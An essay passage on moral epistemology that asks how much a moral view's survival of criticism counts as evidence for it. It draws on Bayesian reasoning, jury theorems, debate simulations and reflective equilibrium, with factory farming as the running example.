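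Irikefe objects that ordinary eyesight would fail this standard. An optician has to see the chart to check a patient's vision, and any check of the optician's own eyes also relied on someone's eyesight. People still have good reason to trust an eye test. This is a fair objection to Cummins's conclusion that intuitions are useless, but it doesn't establish how often they are wrong, and we need at least a rough error rate for the Bayesian calculation.

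Sarah McGrath raises a similar problem about people. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes her as saying that we have no "independent check" on who gets moral questions right, or at least none that isn't itself controversial. She adds that long study of these questions has not brought philosophers to agree. McGrath allows that some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions, but claims that neither they nor the rest of us can tell who they are. Likewise, some way of arguing might be very good at defeating incorrect moral views without anyone being able to show it.

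Sherman replies that we can sometimes have reason to think one side more likely to be mistaken, even if we can't identify experts. People who rely on fallacies, false information or judgment distorted by money are less reliable guides, and we can often detect these faults without first deciding who is right. We could then give a view's survival less weight in some debates than in others, but this doesn't show how much weight it deserves when both sides are honest and well informed.

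### Three substitutes for an answer key

An experimenter could get part of an answer by planting errors in arguments about factory farming, such as false statistics and invalid inferences, and counting how many of the errors critics catch. If critics caught 90 out of 100, errors of that sort would survive about 10% of the time. Experiments on debates about questions with known answers work on a similar principle. But to plant an evaluative error, the experimenter must already know which evaluations are wrong. Critics who reliably spot a bad statistic may be bad at noticing that a view gives too little weight to animals. Planted errors may also be easier to find than sincere ones, since a sincere defender has usually removed the obvious errors.

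Another substitute is to use cases that nearly everyone agrees on. Critics who can't defeat the claim that it is fine to torture puppies for the taste of chocolate are clearly not much of a test. Cummins dismisses this check because he sees no point in giving a test when everyone, including the person tested, already agrees on the answers. Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, think he is too quick. Scientists often check an instrument on part of its range and then rely on it elsewhere, if they understand how it works well enough to expect it to behave the same way. Easy cases could therefore be useful, but only with a theory of why someone who is reliable about them would also be reliable about hard ones. Weinberg and colleagues argue that philosophers do not yet have such a theory.

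Irikefe thinks people judge philosophical cases with the same abilities they use in everyday life, much as an ordinary chess player can understand an unfamiliar position because the board and pieces are the same. This claim covers only "mundane" cases, which could easily happen in a world like ours, and Irikefe accepts that experiments could still show people to be unreliable about some of them. Part of the evidence that the two kinds of judgment are connected comes from Kahane and colleagues (2015), who asked people about dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to his death to save others, and about everyday business misconduct such as padding an expense account. People who endorsed sacrificing the stranger tended to be more lenient about the misconduct, but the correlation was only 0.25, so one set of answers accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The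 correlation also shows only that people's judgments in the two settings are somewhat consistent, and those judgments could be consistently wrong.

Another reason to doubt that success on easy cases carries over to hard ones is that people can settle the easy ones by appealing to values they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral epistemology reports evidence that people everywhere share a few core values, including benevolence, fairness and loyalty. They agree that one should ruin a new suit to save a toddler from a shallow pond because no other value conflicts with benevolence there. The hard cases are mostly the ones in which these values conflict or people interpret them differently. Also, a judge who is already sure that torturing puppies is wrong will reject the opposite view whatever anyone says, so that view's defeat may have nothing to do with the quality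 of the debate.

### Slavery as a test of past debates

The remaining substitute is to look at moral views that people once defended successfully and that nearly everyone now rejects. American slavery is the obvious example because its supporters argued for it at length and in print. *The Pro-Slavery Argument* (1852) collected essays by a judge, a former governor of South Carolina, a novelist and a college president. The former governor, James Henry Hammond, had addressed his to the English abolitionist Thomas Clarkson. In 1845 two Baptist ministers, Richard Fuller of South Carolina and Francis Wayland, the president of Brown University, published a courteous exchange of letters on whether the Bible permits slavery, in which neither persuaded the other. Wayland argued that slavery violates the Bible's moral principles. Fuller answered that the Bible regulates slavery without condemning it,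 so owning slaves cannot be a sin in itself.

So an incorrect view survived criticism from able opponents, at least among the people who already held it. The philosopher David Killoren, whom Sherman discusses, makes the stronger claim that many supporters of slavery had the same facts as its opponents and held logically consistent views, yet found slavery acceptable. If that is right, neither factual nor logical objections could have changed their minds.

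Sherman gives good reasons to doubt it. False beliefs about race were widespread and did much to support slavery in the American South. Enslaved people knew best what slavery was like, and in some places they were the majority, yet most of the surviving opinions are those of the powerful. Southern states also suppressed abolitionist writing, and from 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. Mill would have said that nobody had a right to rely on a view that survived under these conditions.

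According to Sherman, McGrath came to accept that abolitionists had good reason to think that money was distorting their opponents' moral judgment. We know from other subjects that financial interests distort beliefs, so even a person at the time who was unsure whether slavery was wrong could have treated its defenders' confidence with suspicion.

Elizabeth Anderson's account of British abolition suggests that argument alone was a weak test. Her lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014) argues that power biases the moral thinking of the powerful, who can keep dismissing good arguments from people they do not have to answer to. On her account, abolition required what she calls contention, which includes mass petitions, boycotts and resistance by enslaved people, as well as argument. Emancipation then let people see how a society without slavery worked. If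 Anderson is right, slavery's defenders could have survived many more exchanges of letters. One might reply that the petitions and revolts worked by making people attend to arguments they had ignored, which would fit Mill's remark that facts and arguments have no effect until someone brings them before the mind.

All of this assumes that our present verdict is right. Hardly anyone will dispute that verdict on slavery, but judging past beliefs by present ones is less secure as a general method. Mill warns that later ages will reject many opinions common in his own, just as his age had rejected many earlier ones. We also can't use this method to work out what proportion of incorrect views survived criticism, because we remember the ones that lasted for centuries and have forgotten most of those that critics quickly defeated. The history of slavery does show that the proportion isn't close to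 zero when the defenders are powerful and profit from the view.

### Objections that nobody has raised

A view might also survive because the people who would have refuted it never became philosophers. In *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014), Nathan Ballantyne argues that thinking about the philosophers we could have had, but don't, can lead us to give up some of our philosophical beliefs. Pigliucci (2012), in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*, reports an earlier talk in which Ballantyne set out the argument. Many people who could have done philosophy chose other careers, and some philosophers died young. If a group of them had examined our best arguments for a view, they would very likely have found good reasons for us to abandon it. We haven't heard those reasons because of an accident of history, which is a poor basis for confidence in the view.

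By Bayes' rule, the more likely I think it is that a good objection remains unheard, the less confident I should be now. Suppose I think there is an 80% chance that another able critic would raise an objection that would rightly reduce my confidence to 10%. Even if I would become completely certain in the remaining cases, my confidence now should be at most 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%, so I can't reasonably be 70% confident.

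It is less clear that anyone should accept the 80%. One reply is that the missing philosophers would include defenders as well as critics, so their contributions might cancel out. According to Pigliucci, Ballantyne answered this by asking the audience to consider two sources that give conflicting information. Presumably the point is that if one missing expert would have told me to drop my view and another to keep it, I can hardly ignore both. But that is a better reason to become modestly less confident in the view than to give it up. Someone might also reply that their arguments are conclusive, but Ballantyne said they would need reasons to think so.

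Pigliucci responds that we have no access to the arguments of people who don't exist, so we can only keep answering the people who do. That is sensible advice about what to do next, but it doesn't settle how confident we should be in the meantime. He concedes that philosophers have less reason than physicists to think they have already found the serious alternatives, because empirical data rule out far fewer options in philosophy. Ballantyne later developed the argument in a book, *Knowing Our Limits*. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book concludes that we should be less confident in some of our controversial beliefs unless we have a good answer to the problem. Milburn thinks that Ballantyne's arguments fail even for controversial beliefs, but agrees that evidence we don't possess is a real problem.

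If we estimate the survival rates honestly, the Bayesian calculation already accounts for objections that nobody raised. One of the main reasons an incorrect view survives a debate is that nobody there thinks of the objection that would defeat it. Someone who puts the survival rate of incorrect views at 60% partly for this reason has taken Ballantyne's point into account and shouldn't lower their confidence again. His point should instead worry people who put the rate at 10% because they cannot think of a good objection themselves.

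### Whether hostile criticism is a good test

Janice Moulton doubts that attack and defence is a good way to evaluate philosophy. Her essay *A Paradigm of Philosophy*, first published in 1983, describes what she calls the Adversary Paradigm, the assumption that the best or only way to assess a philosophical claim is to expose it to the most extreme opposition. Its supporters think that a claim that survives is more likely to be correct than one that has not been tested this way. They admit that critics and defenders sometimes miss things, but say that philosophy has no better test.

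Moulton accepts adversarial argument as one method among several but objects to its dominance, partly because it lets some weak claims survive too easily. A philosopher can offer a few examples, promise that someone will work out the details later, and then treat every counterexample as one of those details. A vague moral view is likely to survive whether or not it is correct, so its survival is weak evidence that it is correct. Debaters also test claims one at a time, although most claims belong to larger systems of ideas. If a critic refutes one argument, the defender can usually patch it or find another for the same conclusion. Moulton adds that losing a public debate is generally not a good reason to give up a belief, since the loser can often blame their own performance.

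Moulton's most interesting complaint is that arguments designed to defeat an opponent may be poor guides to what we should think. Her example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). Thomson grants that a fetus is a person, then imagines someone who wakes up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless they stay connected for nine months. If that person may disconnect, the fact that a fetus is a person doesn't by itself show that abortion is wrong. Moulton calls the paper excellent but says it doesn't establish whether abortion is wrong, because people who face the decision have to weigh many other things, including their responsibilities to others and the life the child would have. Norcross's story about Fred has a similar limitation. It is a strong objection to the claim that the pleasure of taste justifies the suffering, but a much weaker one to eating meat for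 reasons the story leaves out, such as livelihoods or traditions.

Some of Moulton's critics reply that argument is adversarial by nature. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Trudy Govier reasons that if I argue for a claim, I also argue against its denial, so people who accept the denial are in that respect my opponents. Govier regards rudeness and misrepresentation as "ancillary hostility" that argument can do without. Phyllis Rooney answers that a person can hold a mistaken belief without being anyone's opponent. Scott Aikin separates the aim of argument, which can be cooperative, from its means, which require somebody to put the opposing case. On that understanding, a friendly colleague who looks hard for flaws provides all the opposition an argument needs.

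Joseph Heath argues in *Adversarialism in Philosophy* that philosophers need hostile questions because they have few other ways to catch mistakes. People tend to look for evidence that supports their own theories and not for evidence against them. Medical researchers have controlled studies and referees who check their statistics, and Heath says the academic surgeons he knows rarely ask a speaker hard questions because they expect someone else to catch the mistakes. Philosophers lack those checks, so they have to find the mistakes in discussion. Heath recalls a colleague who argued that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms is a consequentialist document, one that judges rights by their results, and who offered a consequentialist reading of every major right in it. Heath asked what a right would have to look like for such a reading to fail, and the colleague had never thought about it.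 If no possible wording would have counted against the theory, it had not passed a severe test, however many rights it could explain.

Heath and Moulton disagree less than they seem to. He shows that critics find errors which authors miss, and she accepts this but argues that critics find some kinds of error much more easily than others. The likelihood ratio also counts against the idea that the most extreme opposition is automatically the best test. If an audience were so hostile that nine out of ten correct views and nine out of ten incorrect ones failed in front of it, surviving would be impressive, but the ratio would be 1, so survival would give no reason to think a view correct. For survival to be evidence, incorrect views must be more likely to fail than correct ones, and Heath's question about the Charter met that condition without any hostility.

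### When incompatible views all survive

If several incompatible views survive debate, at most one of them is correct, so a person's confidence in them cannot add up to more than 100%. With three such views, the average is at most one third. Someone who started with four rival views at 25% each, and saw debate decisively refute one, could still raise each of the others to about 33%. But they couldn't raise all three any further, however many more debates all three survived. They could become more confident in one only by becoming less confident in another, which would require evidence that favours one over another.

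Normative ethics, the part of philosophy that asks what in general makes acts right or wrong, is roughly in this position. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on its results. Deontologists hold that some duties and rights bind us even when breaking them would have better results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. All three approaches have defenders who know the standard objections thoroughly. In the most recent PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 37% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% towards deontology and 31% towards consequentialism. These figures measure how many philosophers favour each view, not how likely it is to be correct, and respondents could choose more than one answer. Some versions of the theories may be compatible, but where they conflict, an outsider who knew only that all three had survived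 debate would have no reason to be more than about one third confident in any of them.

If three incompatible moral views have all survived debate, at least two of them are incorrect, and we can know this without knowing which two. A long record of such cases could show that a form of debate lets many incorrect views through. A record of agreement could not show in the same way that the debate lets few through, because people can all agree on an incorrect view.

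## When many different critics count for more than one

When a group agrees on an incorrect view, everyone in it has missed the same flaw, which is more likely if they all think alike. A panel of economists who examined the case against factory farming would probably find any weakness in its claims about supply chains, but might have nothing to say about whether fish feel pain. A biologist would notice different things, so the case has been tested more thoroughly if it satisfies an economist and a biologist than if it satisfies two economists who trained together and may have checked the same things.

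### Five critics and their blind spots

Suppose five critics examine a moral view, and each passes it if they find no decisive objection. Each critic passes a correct view 95% of the time and an incorrect one 70% of the time. A pass from one critic is weak evidence that the view is correct, because the likelihood ratio is only 95 ÷ 70, or about 1.36. It would raise someone's confidence in the view from 30% to about 37%.

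If the view passes all five critics, the effect depends on whether their errors are independent. They are independent if one critic missing the flaw in an incorrect view makes the next critic no more likely to miss it. We can then multiply the rates, so a correct view passes all five critics 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time and an incorrect one 0.70⁵ = 17% of the time. The ratio is about 4.6, which by Bayes' rule raises confidence from 30% to about 66%. But if the critics share all their blind spots, they all pass whatever one of them passes. Their five verdicts then contain no more information than one, and confidence rises only to 37%.

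Real critics usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose one in five incorrect views has a flaw that none of these critics can see, and so passes as often as a correct view. If each critic still passes 70% of incorrect views overall, and their errors about the remaining views are independent, confidence rises to about 58%.

| How the critics' errors are related | Correct views that pass all five | Incorrect views that pass all five | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
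|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 77% | 17% | 4.6 | 66% |
| One incorrect view in five has a flaw nobody sees | 77% | 24% | 3.2 | 58% |
| All blind spots shared | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 37% |

In the middle case, more critics of the same kind would help only a little. The ratio can never exceed 5, because none of the critics can tell one in five incorrect views from a correct one, so confidence can never exceed about 68%. I suspect many moral debates are like this. For example, critics may check the facts in very different ways but still miss the same errors because they all grew up eating meat.

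### Condorcet's jury theorem

We shouldn't expect a correct view to pass every critic when there are many. With twenty independent critics of the kind just described, it would pass them all only 36% of the time. We could count votes instead. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, summarise the classic result about voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter votes honestly, independently and with a better than even chance of being right. Then the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

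For example, if eleven independent voters are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 75% of the time. A large group needs only a tiny advantage over chance to do as well. A graph in Grim and Singer (2024), *Supplement to Computational Philosophy*, shows that 5,000 voters who are each right 50.5% of the time also have a correct majority about 75% of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If the eleven voters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that figure further.

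These figures depend heavily on the critics' judgments being independent. If one side of a moral question led a survey of philosophers by 300 votes, and each philosopher had a 51% chance of being right with independent errors, the lead would favour the majority's answer by more than 160,000 to 1. Nobody should be that confident in a moral view because of a survey. Philosophers read the same books and teach each other, so a 300-vote lead is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had judged independently.

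It is also unclear what "right 60% of the time" means for moral questions. A moral realist could take it to mean that 60 out of 100 of a person's moral judgments match the facts, but the score would depend on which questions were chosen. Nearly everyone would score close to 100% on easy ones. There is no obvious reason to expect a score above 50% on questions that have divided thoughtful people for generations, and self-interest could push the score lower, as it probably did when slaveholders judged slavery.

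Perhaps we should consider only one question, such as whether it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat. The correct answer doesn't vary, so the 60% can only mean that 60% of some population gives the correct answer. The theorem then implies that a large random sample will probably have the same majority as the population. That is how opinion polls work, and it doesn't help us find out whether the majority is right.

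A constructivist could interpret the 60% as the chance that someone's present judgment matches what a suitable procedure of reasoning would produce. This chance is probably above one half if people's actual reasoning resembles the ideal kind, but nobody knows how closely it does. An expressivist might interpret it as the chance that a person would keep an attitude after reflecting on it. Two people could then disagree and both be right, and it would be unclear why the majority's attitude should matter more than anyone else's.

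### What critics gain and lose by talking to each other

People in a debate confer with each other, unlike Condorcet's voters. Baccini and colleagues note that any communication within a group makes its members' opinions less independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes simulations by Kevin Zollman in which scientists who share all their results sometimes do worse than scientists who share fewer. When a misleading early result reaches everyone, they can all abandon the better theory before anyone has tested it properly. Later work found that this happens mainly when the problem is hard because there are few scientists, they get little evidence at a time and the theories differ only slightly. Conversation can have a similar effect on AI debaters. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that they can agree more and more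 without keeping several independent opinions.

On the other hand, talking lets one person show the others what they have missed. If only one of eleven critics has noticed a fatal flaw, that critic would lose a vote but might convince the other ten in a debate. Baccini and colleagues cite experiments by Hugo Mercier and Nicolas Claidière (2022) in which large groups gave better answers to mathematical and factual problems after discussing them. People can often recognise a good solution to such a problem even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

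The best-known argument for diverse groups relies on this ability. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled problem solvers who each represent a problem and search for solutions in their own way. A team picked at random from a large pool of capable solvers did better than a team of the best individual performers. Page explained in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004) that the best solvers tend to approach a problem in similar ways and so get stuck in the same places, whereas someone with a different method may be able to continue from where a teammate stopped.

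Hong and Page summarised their result as "diversity trumps ability", and mathematicians have attacked it. Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls their arguments "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions and derives a theorem in which ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeats the simulations and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models don't reliably show whether or when it does. The slogan is probably wrong as a general claim, but the more modest point that similar experts get stuck in similar places seems sound.

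Applying the argument to ethics raises a further difficulty. Hong and Page give all their solvers the same measure of how good a solution is, so when one finds a better solution, the rest accept it. Norcross and Carl Cohen share no such measure, so they disagree about what counts as an improvement.

### Longino's conditions for useful criticism

The philosopher of science Helen Longino has a more detailed account of when criticism improves what a community believes. She argues that scientists need background assumptions to connect their data with their theories, and that people rarely notice an assumption if everyone around them shares it. Someone who doesn't share it has to point it out. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she sets out four conditions under which this can work:

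1. There are recognised places to publish and discuss criticism.
2. The community takes criticism up, so that its beliefs change over time in response.
3. Critics and defenders share some public standards to which both can appeal.
4. Members have roughly equal intellectual authority, which Longino calls "tempered" equality because expertise can still count. Nobody's view prevails because of their power, and nobody goes unheard for lack of it.

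The debate over American slavery failed to meet most of these conditions because of censorship in the South and because enslaved people had almost no authority with those who decided their fate. Fuller and Wayland's letters came closer to meeting Longino's conditions, since both ministers had a place to publish and accepted the Bible as a standard, though they disagreed about how to apply it.

Critics' verdicts also count for less when the critics lack equal authority. If four junior critics defer to a famous professor, their five verdicts count as one, even if the five would have thought differently on their own. Shared standards are the hardest condition to meet in ethics. Critics of the case against factory farming share standards of logic and evidence with its defenders, so they can expose factual and logical errors. But people who disagree about whose suffering matters may be disagreeing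 about the standards themselves.

### How a computer can represent a debate

It is hard to study these effects in real debates, so some philosophers simulate them. Betz (2013), in *Debate Dynamics*, uses simulations to ask whether controversy brings opponents closer to the truth and closer to each other. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, explain his framework and build on it. A debater's position is a list that marks each claim under discussion as true or false. Consider three claims:

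- Fish feel pain.
- Pain in farmed fish would make it wrong to buy them.
- It is wrong to buy farmed fish.

There are 2³ = 8 ways to accept or reject the three claims. The argument from the first two to the third rules out one, which is accepting the first two and rejecting the third. In the model, anyone who holds that position has to leave it by changing their mind about as few claims as possible. They can accept that buying farmed fish is wrong, deny that fish feel pain, or deny that the pain would make buying wrong. The argument gives no reason to choose one of these changes over the others, which is how the Texan could use Norcross's argument to defend farming puppies.

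In the basic version of Handfield and colleagues' model, the computer picks one of the eight positions at random and treats it as the truth. Debaters may use only arguments that do not eliminate it. They start from random positions, so on average half of their beliefs are true. If they keep arguing until every false position is gone, both end up at the truth, but they can move further from it along the way. Suppose all three claims are true, and a debater accepts the first two but rejects the third. After hearing an argument that rules out this combination, the debater might give up the second claim instead of accepting the third, and would then be right about one claim instead of two.

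Agreement is weak evidence at the start of such a debate, because two debaters who begin at the same position have made the same guess, with a one in eight chance of being entirely correct. If arguments later eliminate all but two positions and the debaters still agree, the position they share has roughly a one in two chance of being entirely correct. So their agreement is a better sign of truth when the debate has refuted most of the alternatives.

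Agreement can even result from ignorance. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* models groups whose members have conflicting interests and deliberate with limited information. The members would disagree if they all knew which option was best for them, so they can reach a consensus only when some are mistaken about this. For example, farm workers and animal advocates might agree on a welfare law only because one side has misunderstood what it will do.

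People can also disagree without anyone having reasoned badly. In *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, Kopecky (2025) simulates debaters who hold consistent beliefs and always revise them when a valid argument requires it. The debaters still tend to divide into opposing camps if each keeps looking for arguments that support their own beliefs, but they move closer together if they take each other's beliefs into account. This fits Harth's suggestion that a moral disagreement need not be anyone's fault.

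Kopecky also finds that diversity can make it harder for a group to reach a verdict. Suppose that three people vote on the claims about fish:

| | Fish feel pain | Pain in farmed fish would make it wrong to buy them | It is wrong to buy farmed fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group can contradict itself even when each member's beliefs are consistent, because majority votes can accept both premises of an argument and reject the conclusion that follows from them. In Kopecky's simulations, groups with more diverse opinions were much more likely to contradict themselves in this way. A diverse group may therefore be good at finding objections to a moral view but bad at deciding by vote whether the view has survived them.

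Betz's later paper, *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics* (2021), uses language models to simulate debaters who argue in English and can write new arguments. When the debaters only reacted to existing arguments, they polarised if they were biased towards their own opinions or listened mostly to people like themselves, as in earlier models. When they also wrote their own arguments, the course of the conversation depended mainly on what sort of authors they were. If real debates are similar, who writes the arguments about meat matters as well as who judges them.

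### Biased and stubborn debaters

Baccini and colleagues model a group that discusses a question with one correct answer. Each member starts with a random degree of confidence in that answer, and the average is above 50%. A randomly chosen member then gives an argument for the side they favour, and the others adjust their confidence. Biased members overrate arguments for what they already believe and underrate arguments against it, especially when they are very sure. The group keeps exchanging arguments until everyone is nearly certain of one answer or the other.

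Discussion made correct majorities less common in groups of every size, even when nobody was biased in judging arguments. In unbiased groups of 11, the majority was correct about 84% of the time before discussion and 65% afterwards. In unbiased groups of 501, the figure fell from 83% to 52%, barely better than chance. The large groups typically started with only a narrow correct majority. A narrow majority is enough to win a vote, but it also means the first people to speak are almost as likely to be wrong as right, and a few strong arguments can persuade everyone else.

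Bias helped the smaller groups somewhat, but only because people stopped changing their minds, so fewer groups lost the correct majority they started with. Baccini and colleagues contrast this with a model by Gabriel and O'Connor (2022), in which moderate bias made a correct consensus more likely by keeping people from abandoning good options too soon. The people in that model also kept receiving evidence from the world, which could eventually correct them. It is hard to say what the equivalent of that evidence would be for purely evaluative questions.

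Handfield and colleagues examine a different weakness, which is that people dislike changing their minds. They score each debater by *u* = *wv* − *d*, where *v* is the number of true beliefs they end up with, *d* is the number of times they changed their mind about a claim, and *w* is how much they value truth. A debater with *w* = 4.5 would accept four changes of mind, but not five, to gain one more true belief.

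When nobody makes logical mistakes, the most productive strategy is for each debater to argue from their own beliefs to conclusions they themselves reject. This exposes conflicts in their own positions, so they have to keep changing their minds. If debaters value truth highly (a high *w*), both may be willing to do this. When *w* is moderate, one debater argues this way while the other chooses safer arguments and benefits from the results. When *w* is low, they usually agree to disagree without debating, so only half of their beliefs are true, by chance.

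Caring more about the truth doesn't always make debaters more accurate. For some levels of concern for truth, neither debater can settle on one strategy, because the other could exploit it, so both choose among strategies at random. Within that range, as they value truth more, they choose strategies that are less helpful to the other person more often, and both become less accurate.

If debaters sometimes accept an invalid argument, they can eliminate the truth by accident, and later arguments may lead them further astray. As a result, in long debates, pairs who eventually run out of things to say do better than pairs who never stop arguing. So if critics and defenders make enough mistakes, a moral view that has survived a century of debate has not necessarily passed a better test than one that has survived a decade.

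### The truth in these models comes from outside

In all the models that measure success by closeness to the truth, the researchers have to supply the truth. Handfield and colleagues have the computer choose it at random, Baccini and colleagues label one answer correct, and Hong and Page assign a value to every solution. They can then count how often the group finds the right answer, which nobody can do for a real moral debate.

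The modellers also decide how much of an advantage the true view has in argument, and this largely explains why their results differ. In Handfield and colleagues' basic model, no argument can refute the truth, so persistent argument leads towards it. Baccini and colleagues give both sides equally strong arguments, so discussion mostly amplifies whichever side does well early on. We can't tell which model better describes the debate about meat without knowing whether the correct side has better arguments, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the models.

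Choosing the moral truth before the debate begins is also odd for a constructivist, who thinks the outcome of suitable reasoning determines that truth. Kopecky avoids this problem by measuring only consistency and polarisation, which debaters could check for themselves, but a group can be consistent and united and still be wrong.

### Who is missing from the debate

Ballantyne's missing philosophers are absent by accident. Other people are absent because they are poor, lack the right education or have no power, and their absence damages the critics' independence more. If the same process keeps out everyone with a certain kind of experience, the remaining critics may disagree about a great deal and still share a blind spot. The respondents to the PhilPapers survey know the arguments about eating animals well, but probably very few of them have worked in a slaughterhouse or depended on a fish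 farm for their income.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two relevant models. In one, by Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel (2022), people trust findings from other social groups less than findings from their own. This can help a mixed community on difficult problems, because its members are slower to settle on a false theory. In the other, by Jingyi Wu (2023), a dominant group ignores or discounts what a marginalised group has learned. The marginalised group still learns from everyone, and can end up with more accurate beliefs than the dominant group. Enslaved people may have been in this position, since they knew their owners' arguments for slavery as well as what slavery was like.

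Pigs and fish can't take part in the debate about factory farming, however it is reformed. People who study or work with animals can report some of what other participants overlook, though some of these people earn their living from the industry.

The example of the five critics shows roughly how much one outsider adds. If all five share their blind spots and pass a view, confidence in it rises from 30% to 37%, and another five critics like them would not change it. Suppose the next critic is an outsider, no more perceptive than the others, whose errors are independent of theirs. Confidence rises to about 44% if the outsider also passes the view and falls to about 9% if the outsider finds a decisive objection.

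## Reflective equilibrium: testing a moral view against one's own judgments

People can test a moral view against their own judgments, as well as against those of critics, which they may not share. Most moral philosophers do this whenever they try out a principle on an example. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the procedure its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person adjusts their judgments about cases and their general principles to each other until the two fit, a state called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the procedure as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Its supporters usually think that reaching this state justifies a person's moral view, even if nobody else agrees with it.

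### Judgments, principles and revisions

Suppose Dana, who eats meat, hears Norcross's story about Fred and his puppies. She starts from what Rawls calls her considered judgments, the ones she makes confidently when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain or lose. She is sure that Fred acts wrongly, that hunting foxes for fun is wrong, and that buying factory-farmed meat is fine.

Rawls's conditions are hard to apply here. Dana enjoys meat, so she gains if it is fine to buy it, and a strict reader would discard that judgment but keep the one about Fred. The requirement to be calm is also difficult. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, cite the philosopher Norman Daniels's worry that excluding judgments people make when upset may beg moral questions. Someone upset by slaughterhouse footage may be judging badly, or may be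 seeing what matters for the first time.

Next, Dana looks for principles that would explain her judgments. One candidate is that it is wrong to make animals suffer severely for the sake of human pleasure, or to pay others to do it. This explains why what Fred does is wrong, and why fox hunting is wrong, but it also implies that her shopping is wrong. She can change her mind about meat, or she can amend the principle, perhaps by exempting customary practices. But fox hunting is customary too, so with that exemption she would have to give up her judgment that it is wrong. She keeps adjusting her principles and judgments until nothing needs changing. Any judgment can be revised, and Rawls called even our firmest convictions only "provisional fixed points".

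If Dana stops once her principles match her starting judgments, with a few irregularities smoothed out, she is in narrow reflective equilibrium. Rawls and Daniels described this version without endorsing it. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from other subjects. In her case these include the biology of pain, the economics of supply chains, and psychological explanations of why people feel more for puppies than for piglets. Ideally she would consider every plausible principle and every argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

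Background theories can give a false sense of support. Suppose Dana adopts Carl Cohen's principle that full moral standing belongs to kinds of beings capable of moral reflection. She backs it with a theory that morality is an arrangement among beings who can make claims on one another. If she accepts the theory only because it lets her go on buying meat, it adds nothing to the support her judgment about meat already gave the principle. Daniels therefore proposed an independence constraint, which requires a background theory to support a principle on grounds at least partly separate from the judgments the principle was meant to fit. Dana's theory would meet this constraint if she had other reasons to accept it, for instance that it explained why promises bind us.

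### A computer model of the method

Descriptions like this one leave a lot open, such as when Dana should give up a judgment and when she should amend a principle. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer program that has to make these choices. The program represents a person's state as a set of commitments, which are the claims they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles. It scores each state on three qualities, and each score is at most 1:

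- *Account* (A) measures how well the theory matches the commitments. It is 1 if the theory implies all of them and nothing else.
- *Systematicity* (S) rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles. With *p* principles that imply *c* claims, counting the principles themselves, it is 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)².
- *Faithfulness* (F) measures how many starting commitments the person has kept. If they have denied or dropped *d* of them, and the topic has *n* claims, it is 1 − (*d*/*n*)².

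The total is Z = α₁A + α₂S + α₃F, where the three weights add up to 1. The program picks the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats until neither changes. The total never falls, so the process always ends.

Dana's problem is small enough to work through by hand. Take five claims:

1. Fred acts wrongly.
2. It is fine to buy factory-farmed meat.
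3. It is wrong to hunt foxes for fun.
4. It is wrong to make animals suffer severely for human pleasure.
5. Animal suffering never makes a human pleasure wrong.

Claim 4 implies claims 1 and 3 and rules out claim 2. Claim 5, which the Texan might accept, implies claim 2 and rules out claims 1 and 3. Dana starts with claims 1, 2 and 3. The totals below use weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Freivogel (2023) chose these weights for a series of simulations in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*

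| Where Dana could end up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all three judgments as separate principles | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.944 |
| Adopts claim 4 and gives up her judgment about meat | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Adopts claim 5 and gives up her judgments about Fred and foxes | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.984 |

The program leads Dana to claim 4, so she agrees with Norcross. But claim 4 beats claim 5 only because it requires her to give up one starting judgment instead of two. If she had started out thinking that fox hunting was fine, the two totals would swap, and she would approve of Fred. A real person might hold the judgment about Fred far more firmly than the one about foxes. The model gives both judgments equal weight, though Beisbart and colleagues say differences in strength would be easy to add.

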